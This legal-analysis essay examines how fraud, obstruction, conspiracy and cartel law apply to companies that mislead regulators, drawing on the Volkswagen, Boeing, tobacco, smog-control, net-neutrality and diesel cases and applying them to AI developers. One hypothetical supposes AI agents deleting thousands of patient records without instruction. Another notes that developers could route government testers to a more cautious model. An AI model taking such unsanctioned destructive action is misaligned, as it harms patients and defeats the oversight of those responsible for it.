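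The company that ran eleven hacking tests and reported ten would therefore have a good defence if it sent the results to CAISI voluntarily and no law required it to send them all. It would lose much of that defence if its covering letter falsely described the ten as its complete results. The Justice Department takes the view in *Concealment*, another part of its manual, that section 1001 also covers half-truths if there is a duty to speak the truth.

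Section 1001 covers statements to Congress only in administrative business, including legally required filings, and in investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. It would not normally cover a letter in which developers told a senator that testing would cost ten times their real estimate. Developers who gave the same figure in a written answer to a committee's investigation could be committing a crime, and a witness who repeated it under oath could face a perjury charge.

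### Obstruction and the destruction of records

Section 1505 makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct a pending proceeding before a federal agency or an inquiry by either house of Congress or a congressional committee. Acting corruptly means having an improper purpose, and can include making misleading statements or withholding documents. The usual maximum sentence is again five years. Prosecutors need an actual proceeding, such as the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies. An informal exchange of emails between a developer and an agency might not qualify.

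Prosecutors do not need a pending proceeding to bring charges under section 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It covers anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct or influence an investigation, or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Eghbal Saffarinia* (2024) shows how far section 1519 extends. Saffarinia was a senior official in the housing department's inspector general's office, where he oversaw technology contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Federal rules required him to file an annual report listing most debts above $10,000. He left out an $80,000 loan from a friend whose company had won work from the office, and a $90,000 loan from a neighbour. A jury convicted him on seven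 counts, three of them under section 1519, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day.

Saffarinia argued on appeal that an agency's routine review of a form was too informal for section 1519 to cover. He cited the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Marinello*, which had excluded the ordinary processing of tax returns from an obstruction offence in the tax code. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had written section 1519 much more broadly than the tax offence, partly to stop courts from distinguishing between formal and informal inquiries.

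If Congress required AI developers to file safety reports with a federal agency, a developer could therefore be charged under section 1519 for filing a deliberately false report or deleting test logs to hide them from the agency, even before anyone had opened an investigation. A developer that deleted the same logs on its normal schedule, without thinking about the agency, would lack the necessary intent.

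### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and also build a car that would sell well enough. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how they wrote software to cheat the official laboratory test. The software recognised the test's published driving pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

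Volkswagen's software went undetected for years because regulators tested the cars in a predictable way. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements for certain Volkswagen cars that differed greatly from the laboratory results. Federal and Californian regulators then questioned the company for more than 18 months. Its employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical faults, following what the Justice Department called a strategy of disclosing as little as possible. They also issued a software update that they described as an improvement but that helped the cars recognise a test. Employees later destroyed documents.

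Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy under section 371, obstruction of justice, and importing cars using false statements. The conspiracy was to defraud the United States and the company's customers and to violate the Clean Air Act. Judge Sean Cox accepted an agreement under which the company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty; DW's *VW settles US criminal charges* (2017) gives the date as 21 April. The sentence included three years' probation under an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Volkswagen agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees, most of whom were thought to be in Germany.

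An AI developer could easily copy Volkswagen's scheme by sending requests from government testers' accounts to a more cautious model than the one its customers use. The case suggests that testers should sometimes use ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

### Boeing's pilots and the aviation regulator

Boeing deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its 737 MAX without using special software to do so. The aircraft had larger engines than the previous 737, which made the nose pitch up during an extreme turn at high speed, so Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the FAA to let existing 737 pilots learn the new aircraft in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Required training in a full-flight simulator would have cost airlines much more and made the aircraft harder to sell.

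The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) sets out the facts Boeing admitted. In June 2015 a Boeing pilot and colleagues told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that MCAS could activate only in an extreme turn, as Boeing had first designed it. Boeing then extended the system to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds used around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally agreed to a computer course.

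On 15 November 2016 the pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague, who replied that it was not a lie because nobody had told them. Both men now knew that the FAA was relying on outdated information and that they were responsible for correcting it, but neither told the agency. A week later the first pilot asked the FAA to delete a reference to MCAS from its training report, saying that the system operated outside normal flight. The FAA removed all mention of MCAS, and it was also left out of airlines' manuals.

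A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was the criminal penalty, which equaled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

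In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, according to the case history in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. The following May, under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its conduct violated section 371, and the department agreed to drop the case. Boeing promised to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million for the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

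Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety, but said he had no authority to reject it, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reported that prosecutors had argued a jury trial might leave Boeing with no further punishment. The families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal, though it noted that prosecutors could refile the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

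Boeing has therefore admitted the crime without being convicted of it. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. No court had to decide whether the pilots' silence breached a specific legal duty, the kind the government failed to find in Safavian's case. The pilots' request to delete MCAS from the report made the case stronger than one about silence alone, because they gave the FAA a reason they knew was out of date.

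In both the Volkswagen and Boeing cases, the people who agreed to deceive the regulator worked together at one company. Under *Copperweld*, a company's officers cannot form an illegal agreement among themselves under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but they can still conspire under section 371. Prosecutors could therefore charge an AI developer whose engineers had agreed to doctor a test, even without proof that it had coordinated with other developers.

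### Facebook's answers to the European Commission

The European Union can fine a company for misleading a regulator without proving a conspiracy or an intent to mislead. When Facebook asked for approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission, first in its notification and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced privacy policy changes that allowed users' phone numbers to be linked with Facebook identities.

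The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports the Commission's finding that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The Commission treated Facebook's two answers as separate infringements and concluded that the company had been at least negligent. The maximum fine was 1 per cent of turnover, and the Commission reduced the fine because Facebook had admitted the breach and cooperated. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible. It fined Facebook for failing to give it accurate information, even though that information would not have changed its decision.

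Until then the Commission had rarely used this power, and its largest such fine had been €50,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). The AI Act likewise allows fines for negligence. A developer that gave the AI Office a wrong answer because its lawyers had not asked its engineers could be fined in Europe, whereas an American prosecutor would have to show that someone knew the answer was false.

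### Three agreements between AI developers

Suppose AI agents from three developers, working together for a hospital chain, delete thousands of patient records without being told to. The US health department opens a formal investigation. The developers' heads of safety agree to blame a hospital employee, and each sends the department a letter with the same story.

This is the clearest crime of the three. Each letter is a false statement under section 1001, and the agreement becomes a conspiracy to defraud the United States once someone acts on it. The formal investigation makes a charge under section 1505 possible, and anyone who edited the agents' logs to fit the story would risk prosecution under section 1519. It would not matter whether the developers had to answer the department.

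A prosecutor would have to prove that the heads of safety knew the story was false and meant to mislead the department. Messages like the Boeing pilots' would be the best evidence. A developer would have a defence if it had repeated the story because the other two assured it that their logs supported the story. If the three had compared logs and honestly reached the wrong conclusion, none of them would have committed these crimes.

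The developers' liability also depends on who received the letter. If they told the story only to California's Office of Emergency Services, section 1001 would generally not apply, because it covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction. The state could seek civil penalties from large developers under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but only if the incident involved such a risk. If the developers also deceived the public for years, they might face a civil racketeering case like the one the federal government brought against tobacco companies.

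**Leaving out results.** In a second case, the developers agree to omit their worst test results from their safety reports. Suppose first that a federal statute requires them to send every result to the Commerce Department. The statute would create the specific duty that was missing in *Safavian*, so each developer that deliberately left out a result could be guilty of concealment. Their agreement could be a conspiracy to defraud the United States. A prosecutor would have to show that the people responsible knew about the results, knew they had to report them, and left them out on purpose. A developer that discarded a test because the equipment had failed might reasonably believe it had no result to report.

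No federal statute currently imposes this duty, so the same omissions would mostly lead to civil penalties for large developers in California, or to fines in the EU if the omissions made an answer to an Article 91 request incomplete. If the developers omitted results only from voluntary reports to CAISI, silence alone would probably not be an offence under section 1001. A prosecutor might instead use section 371 and argue that agreeing to leave the same results out of every report was dishonest. The developers would answer that withholding results they had no duty to disclose is not deceit, and *Safavian* would support that argument.

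**Refusing openly.** In the last case, the developers announce at a press conference that they will not comply with a new federal testing law. They tell the government exactly what they are doing, so under *Hammerschmidt* they are not conspiring to defraud it. They would still be breaking the testing law, and would face whatever civil penalties it set and the antitrust risks of a joint refusal.

If Congress made it an offence to deny testers access, developers who agreed to refuse openly could be charged under the other half of section 371, which covers agreements to commit a federal offence and does not require deceit. Prosecutors would have to prove the agreement to deny access and the intent that the new offence required. If the new offence were a misdemeanour with a maximum of six months in prison, the sentence for conspiracy could not exceed six months either.

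The developers could also lose the protection of *Hammerschmidt* by lying about their reasons. If they invented a security flaw on their call and then announced that it made admitting testers unsafe, they would be trying to obstruct the agency by deceit.

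## Industry schemes on the record: tobacco, smog control and fake public comments

Volkswagen and Boeing each misled a regulator without help from a competitor. In the American tobacco, car and broadband industries, rivals acted together or were accused of doing so. A judge found the cigarette makers liable for racketeering after a nine-month trial. The car makers settled an antitrust suit over smog-control equipment without admitting anything. The broadband companies paid for a campaign that sent millions of fake comments to a regulator, but investigators did not find that they had broken the law.

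### How the cigarette makers kept a question open

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette makers met to discuss the public's growing fear that smoking was dangerous, and they jointly hired a public relations firm. They also agreed that no company would compete by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than others, according to *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the government's later case against the industry. Advertising a safer cigarette would have implied that ordinary ones were harmful.

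On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. The advertisement claimed that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that scientists needed to do more research. The industry held this position for more than forty years.

To maintain this position, the companies created joint organisations, chiefly the Tobacco Institute and a research committee that became the Council for Tobacco Research, and filled the boards with their own executives. The two bodies issued press releases, trained company representatives in the industry's message and tested some cigarettes. They also paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. Judge Gladys Kessler's trial opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006)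 describes a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" at the institute and special accounts for research that lawyers helped to direct. When secondhand smoke became a public concern, the manufacturers set up a Center for Indoor Air Research, which gave their studies an appearance of independence.

The tobacco companies' internal files contradicted what they told the public. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that the company was selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer warned the company's president that a research project sponsored by several manufacturers had found that smoke exposure causes emphysema. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations admitted to its president that the industry was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". After an independent study in 1981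 linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, the institute advertised that the study contained a statistical error. According to the industry's own consultants, the institute knew there was no such error.

Tobacco companies benefited from an official measurement of low-tar cigarettes. The FTC let them advertise the tar and nicotine content recorded by a standard laboratory method. But the companies' research had shown that people who switched to low-tar brands unknowingly made up for the missing nicotine by puffing harder and more often or by covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they took in more tar than advertised. William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified that the industry understood this better than government scientists did, and that his supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly.

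Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise a test. The cigarette makers knew that a test didn't reflect how people smoked, but they based their advertising on its results. Like the cigarette makers, an AI developer could discover that a standard government test missed half the dangerous requests its model would answer in ordinary use, and then advertise the model as safe because it had passed.

### The racketeering case

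In 1999 the federal government sued nine manufacturers and the two trade organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress wrote the statute for organised crime, but it covers any person or company that takes part in running an "enterprise" through a pattern of racketeering. The enterprise can be an informal group of companies and individuals. A pattern requires at least two acts of racketeering, and mail fraud and wire fraud both count. A separate provision covers conspiracy to violate the statute.

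To prove mail fraud, the government had to show a scheme to defraud and a mailing that helped carry it out. The mailing itself could be truthful, so a routine letter about paying for a research project could count as an act of racketeering if the project was part of the scheme. Some of the letters in the tobacco case were of this kind. The companies' own admissions established 79 of the acts the government alleged.

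The trial began in September 2004 before Judge Kessler, without a jury. She heard 84 witnesses in person, received written testimony from 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 she issued a 1,682-page opinion, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She found that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise and had agreed, explicitly and implicitly, to do so. She also found that they had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, low-tar cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to young people, and had suppressed documents and research.

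The government did not prove everything it alleged. The companies had agreed in 1953 not to advertise one brand as safer than another, but Kessler found insufficient evidence that they had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had never identified a person who meant to deceive anyone. They said she had combined what scientists in one office knew with what executives in another said, and called the result fraud. The D.C. Circuit agreed that such "collective intent" was legally doubtful, but upheld the ruling because there was enough evidence about particular senior people. Philip Morris's president, for example, had denied on television in 1971 that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had given him information to the contrary.

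For most of the statements, the court inferred that executives knew they were false from the circumstances in which they were made. A company had established a fact through research and acknowledged it in internal memos, and then a senior executive who could be expected to follow such matters had publicly denied it. The court also accepted that an executive who recklessly disregarded whether a statement was true could have the necessary intent.

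This reasoning would matter in a fraud case against an AI developer. If a junior tester had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the chief executive's public denial would not automatically be fraudulent. The case would be much stronger if the company had discussed the finding in several reports to senior management and had changed its product plans because of it.

One manufacturer, Liggett, left the conspiracy. It admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and it helped the federal government and state attorneys general with their cases against its competitors. Kessler found Liggett liable for its earlier conduct but imposed no injunction on it.

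### Why petitioning did not protect the tobacco companies

The cigarette makers argued that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected many of their statements because the statements were part of a debate about how government should regulate smoking. The D.C. Circuit rejected this defence. It relied on its earlier decisions to hold that the doctrine does not protect statements the speaker knows are false or misleading. It said the companies would have had a better argument if they had been sincerely mistaken.

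R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, which it said had extended the fraud laws to opinions about public policy for the first time. It also repeated the complaint that nobody had found an individual with a specific intent to defraud. That complaint was weak, given the evidence about senior executives, but the concern about opinions is reasonable. A company that says "more research is needed" is expressing a view about what science requires, and punishing it for being wrong could discourage honest disagreement. The D.C. Circuit answered that the companies had not held the views they expressed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 28 June 2010 (*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, 2010).

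The ruling does not necessarily conflict with the Third Circuit's decision in the Merck vaccine case, although it appears to, because Merck faced an antitrust claim over statements to an agency, whereas the tobacco companies faced a fraud claim. The D.C. Circuit also denied the tobacco companies protection because they had aimed their statements at consumers. Kessler had excluded six instances of testimony to Congress because she thought the doctrine protected them. The appeals court did not decide whether she was right, because the government had proved so many other acts.

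Suppose AI developers jointly told hospitals that their models never invented a patient's test results, although each company's own tests showed that the models did. They could hardly defend this as petitioning, because they would be deceiving customers to sell a product. If they said this only to a Senate committee, the tobacco case would help a prosecutor less. The D.C. Circuit's language about known falsehoods is broad enough to cover the testimony, but the court did not decide that question. The mail and wire fraud laws also protect money and property, so a lie told only to avoid supervision fits them less well than it fits conspiracy to defraud the United States.

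### Remedies without damages

The tobacco companies did not have to give up any past profits. During the trial, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government could not recover them under civil RICO, because the statute lets courts prevent future violations rather than take away the gains from old ones. Kessler lamented that the ruling limited what she could order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She refused to order a national programme to help people stop smoking or to appoint a monitor for the companies.

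Kessler instead ordered most of the manufacturers to stop making false statements about cigarettes, to drop terms such as "light" and "low tar", and to publish corrections. They also had to give the government detailed marketing data and stay out of the management of the old joint bodies. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order in 2009 but vacated four parts of it. One was the requirement to display corrections in shops, according to a later U.S. District Court opinion. The appeals court also dismissed the case against the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research because neither still existed.

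The corrections took years to reach the public. In 2015 an appeals court overturned wording that would have had the companies admit they had "deliberately deceived" Americans, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA* by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against that wording. The advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018. The parties later negotiated a new set of signs for nearly 200,000 stores, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*. The dates for the signs were October 2023, almost seventy years after the Frank Statement, to June 2025.

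Companies can continue a joint body's work after closing it. In 1998 several tobacco manufacturers settled lawsuits by most of the states and agreed to dissolve the Center for Indoor Air Research. Two days after the signing, Lorillard's general counsel wrote to three competitors about a plan to reinstate it. In 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with the centre's old offices, telephone numbers and board. The D.C. Circuit agreed, partly for this reason, that the companies were likely to break the law again.

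The order has helped outsiders by keeping the evidence available. According to the Justice Department, the companies had to make documents from certain lawsuits public for another 15 years and pay more than $6 million towards the database that holds them. One email shows how a company can try to reduce funding for an enforcement action. *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*, a SourceWatch wiki page, describes a January 2000 message in which a Philip Morris lawyer thanked colleagues for their lobbying over the federal lawsuit and credited them with reducing its funding. He may have exaggerated their success, and *Noerr* would generally protect such lobbying anyway.

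### The smog-control agreement

In the 1950s and 1960s the federal government encouraged American car makers to work together on equipment to reduce exhaust fumes. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, contending that they had cooperated "to impede, rather than promote, pollution control", as Time put it. The government named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them. It alleged that the conspiracy had lasted from 1953 to 1969, according to Pop History Dig, a website on popular history.

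The dispute centred on a 1955 agreement to share patents on pollution-control devices. Such an agreement can speed up progress. If Ford invents a better device and every manufacturer may use it, all new cars can become cleaner within a few years, without delays from royalty disputes.

The same agreement can also remove the incentive to invent anything. If a company spent $20 million developing a device but had to share the patent, its rivals would get the invention without paying for the research, and the company would gain no advantage in selling cars. Each company might then decide on its own to spend less. The government went further and alleged that the companies had agreed to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing the equipment. If nobody produces a working device, a regulator will struggle to show that a strict standard is achievable, and all the companies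 avoid the cost of fitting one.

The suit also alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete when they bought patents from outsiders. Without such an agreement, an independent inventor with a good device could offer it to several manufacturers and hope that one would buy it to get ahead of the others. One inventor, William Sturtz, tried to join the case because the companies had not bought his smog device, but the judge turned him down.

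The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the government and the companies agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. The decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emissions standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

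Many states, counties and cities objected to the settlement. Some, including New York and Los Angeles County, wanted to sue the companies for triple damages. Under the Clayton Act, a judgment that the government wins at trial can serve as initial evidence of liability in such suits, but a consent decree entered before trial cannot. The objectors therefore asked the court to force a trial or to make the companies admit liability. The companies said they would not settle if they had to admit liability.

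Judge Curtis (1970), in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, approved the decree anyway. He reasoned that it gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial, many years sooner and without the risk of losing. That risk was real because the government was relying on a "novel and unadjudicated theory" and knowledgeable people disagreed about who would win. He also had the Justice Department keep the grand jury evidence so that private claimants could request it for good cause. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1970.

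The decree shows that the government made a serious accusation and that the companies accepted limits on their future conduct, but not that they had delayed pollution control. People who call the case a proven conspiracy are therefore treating an allegation as a finding. The companies' refusal to admit liability also tells us little, since an innocent company facing damages claims from half the country would have refused too.

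Private claimants still had to prove their own cases, and in April 1970 a judicial panel brought a nationwide group of their lawsuits together in California. According to a 1973 ruling in this litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, some claimants relied on the 1955 patent agreement and on other acts of delay that the judge called "somewhat undefined". They conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay, or of any conspiracy to stop other manufacturers from developing the devices.

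The car makers accepted the ban on a united front as part of a bargain, giving up some of their freedom to petition together. The decree therefore does not show that AI developers would break the law by submitting a joint comment on testing standards.

The smog suit is still the closest American forerunner of the argument that AI developers could violate antitrust law by agreeing not to compete over safety. If developers could win customers by building better ways to detect dangerous behaviour, an agreement not to introduce any before 2030 would suppress a kind of competition that the government tried to protect in 1969. A plaintiff could cite the suit as an example of the theory but not as a precedent, because no court ruled on the theory. The European Commission's later decision on the German diesel cartel is more useful as a precedent.

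In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed not to renew the decree. The court approved the agreement, then withdrew its approval because the parties had not followed the procedure that Congress required for such a change.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all online content equally and not block it, slow it down or charge to speed it up. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and invited public comments. It received more than 22 million. In a report published in May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

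About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign to repeal net neutrality that the broadband industry had paid for. One student submitted another 7.7 million in favour of keeping it, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). There was fraud on both sides, but only the industry's side involved a group of companies with a large budget.

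The industry's money came through Broadband for America, a non-profit group that spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or roughly 50 cents per fake comment. MediaPost reported that three of the country's largest broadband companies also helped fund the campaign, but James did not name them. Broadband for America's website listed AT&T and Comcast as members, according to Fortune (2021), but membership does not show that either was one of the three.

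The companies wanted to show widespread public support for repeal. According to internal documents, this would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". Law & Crime reported that a broadband executive who had once chaired the FCC emailed the group to advise that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. The campaign also paid for half a million letters to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*.

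A lobbying firm hired six "lead generators", companies that collect people's personal details and sell them to marketers. Most of the comments were supposed to come from people who signed up for an unrelated offer, such as discounted children's films or a free trial of a male enhancement product. Next to the offer, the lead generator would ask them to join the campaign, then send the FCC a comment in the name of anyone who agreed.

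Lead generators fabricated people's agreement, using names copied from old marketing lists and from data exposed in a breach. One comment carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier. Another New Yorker found a comment in their dead father's name and called it "extremely sick and disrespectful".

New York penalised six lead generators, whose settlements came to about $5 million. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000, and all three accepted rules for future campaigns. These three had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments to federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency. The other three, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay a total of $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

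The broadband companies paid no penalty because James found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud. She did not conclude that they had broken New York law, though she said their conduct raised serious concerns. According to Fortune, people running the campaign had ignored warning signs.

The distinction makes legal sense, because *Noerr* lets companies lobby together and they should not automatically be guilty of fraud when a contractor cheats them by supplying fake supporters. Its weakness is that fake supporters served the companies' purpose just as well as real ones, which gave the companies little reason to check.

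Suppose three AI developers pay a lobbying firm to collect comments from small businesses against a testing rule, and a subcontractor invents two million of them. If the developers didn't know, they would probably be in the same position as the broadband companies. If an employee had told them that 300 of the 500 supposed supporters in a sample did not exist, and they then ordered another million comments, a prosecutor could argue that they knew they were buying fake comments.

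### What investigators could prove in each case

| | Tobacco | Smog control | Net neutrality comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A court found an explicit and implicit agreement to defraud smokers | The companies shared patents; no court found an agreement to delay devices | Companies jointly funded a campaign; no finding that they agreed to fake comments |
| Falsehood | Denials of disease, addiction and other facts | The antitrust claim did not depend on one | Comments in the names of people who had not written them |
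| Knowledge | Senior executives knew or recklessly disregarded the truth | No finding | No evidence that the funders had direct knowledge |
| Audience | Mainly smokers and potential smokers | No finding that anyone was deceived | The FCC and, through letters, Congress |
| How evidence emerged | Court-ordered disclosure and former employees | Grand jury investigation, mostly kept from the public | Journalists, then the state attorney general |
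| Result | Liability and an injunction | Consent decree without admission | Settlements with lead generators only |

Investigators could easily prove that companies in all three industries were working together. The cigarette makers announced their cooperation in newspapers, the car makers had a written patent agreement, and Broadband for America had a website. Investigators found it much harder to prove that the companies had agreed to do something unlawful, or that the people who paid for a deception knew about it. An AI trade association's minutes might therefore be more useful evidence than its list of members, especially if they recorded a plan to withhold something from a regulator.

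The cigarette makers' knowledge was easier to prove than the broadband companies' because the cigarette makers employed both the scientists who discovered the facts and the executives who denied them. A lobbying firm and several lead generators stood between the broadband companies and the fake comments. An AI developer that tests its own models would resemble a cigarette maker in this respect. It would have a better defence if it hired an outside laboratory that altered the results without telling it.

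The legal standard for intent may also have made a difference. The D.C. Circuit accepted reckless disregard for the truth as sufficient, whereas James's explanation for not penalising the broadband companies depended on whether they had direct knowledge. If ignoring obvious warnings had been enough under New York law, investigators would have had more reason to examine what the companies' executives had seen. They might still have found that the warnings never went beyond the lobbying firm.

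These cases are better evidence of how rivals organise and conceal joint activity than of how they resist an inspection, because none centred on a company refusing to give a regulator something it owed. The tobacco companies' main victims were smokers, and the smog suit concerned competition between manufacturers. The net neutrality campaign came closest to that, but its organisers misled the FCC about public opinion rather than about their own products.

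### The problem of undetected schemes

These schemes became public because someone investigated them, so they are a poor sample of industry schemes in general. Schneier on Security (2021) observed that the fake comments were discovered because the operation was relatively crude, and warned that AI could generate genuine-seeming comments at scale. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign* says its reporters investigated the comments in 2019, two years before James published her findings. A contractor who varied the wording and avoided using dead people's names might have escaped both investigations.

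Innocent cases are just as hard to count. Many industries have trade associations, pay for research and agree on what to tell the public. Suppose 100 industries do all three, and five are hiding what they know about a danger. An observer who accused every such industry would catch all five and wrongly accuse 95. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever somebody points to a resemblance between AI developers and cigarette makers.

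The D.C. Circuit accepted that companies may often give hidden support to favourable research about their products without any intention to defraud. In the tobacco case, the secrecy counted against the companies because it had lasted so long and other evidence showed that they knew their statements were false. If AI developers set up a joint research institute, paying for it would not show that they were hiding anything. A message telling the institute's director to hide a test result from regulators would be much better evidence of concealment.

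## Cartel decisions and the economics of joint non-compliance

The American smog suit ended without a ruling on whether car makers may agree to hold back cleaner technology. In 2021 the European Commission ruled that they may not, and fined German manufacturers for colluding on diesel exhaust cleaning. In 2025 it fined 15 car makers and their trade association for colluding on the recycling of old cars. Economists have used the diesel case to explain why companies might jointly break a rule that each would obey on its own.

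### The diesel agreement

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which are poisonous. Many newer diesel cars spray AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to turn these gases into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank, which takes up boot space, or more frequent refills.

On 25 June 2009, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 8 July 2021*. For most manufacturers this meant 8 to 10 litres, enough for 10,000 kilometres. The companies coordinated tank sizes and refill intervals until 1 October 2014. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use and signalled that none of them would try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

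The plan partly failed because the companies never settled on a uniform tank size and built much larger tanks than they had discussed. The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction of competition by object, so it did not have to show that any car had become dirtier. It also did not find that the cars broke emissions law. Volkswagen's prosecution in the United States for cheating on emissions tests was a separate matter.

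The Commission was protecting competition to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Wolters Kluwer legal commentary *Uncharted legal territory* describes the decision as the first in a cartel case to rest solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing, market-sharing or limit on output. The Commission cut each fine by 20 per cent because the case was novel. BMW thought the cut too small and objected to the use of the normal rules on fines.

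Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Volkswagen, which had also supplied evidence, paid about €502 million and BMW paid about €373 million, for a total of €875 million. All three admitted taking part, unlike the American car makers in 1969.

The Commission based the fines on each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with AdBlue systems. It took 16 per cent of those sales for each of the 5.27 years the cartel lasted and added another 16 per cent as a deterrent, so the starting figure came to about one year's sales. The stricter emission limit did not apply to all new cars until September 2015, and most of the models with these systems came out after 2013, so the fines had little connection with the pollution that followed.

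Under the Commission's reasoning, AI developers could break competition law by agreeing to do no more safety testing than a statute required, even if each complied with the statute.

### The agreement not to pay dismantlers

European law requires car makers to ensure that the last owner of a worthless car can hand it to a licensed dismantler free of charge. The dismantler must then drain the fluids, remove usable parts and send the rest for shredding. For more than 15 years, manufacturers coordinated to avoid paying for this work, under what they called a "Zero-Treatment-Cost" strategy, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicles recycling*. The European Commission announced the fines on 1 April 2025.

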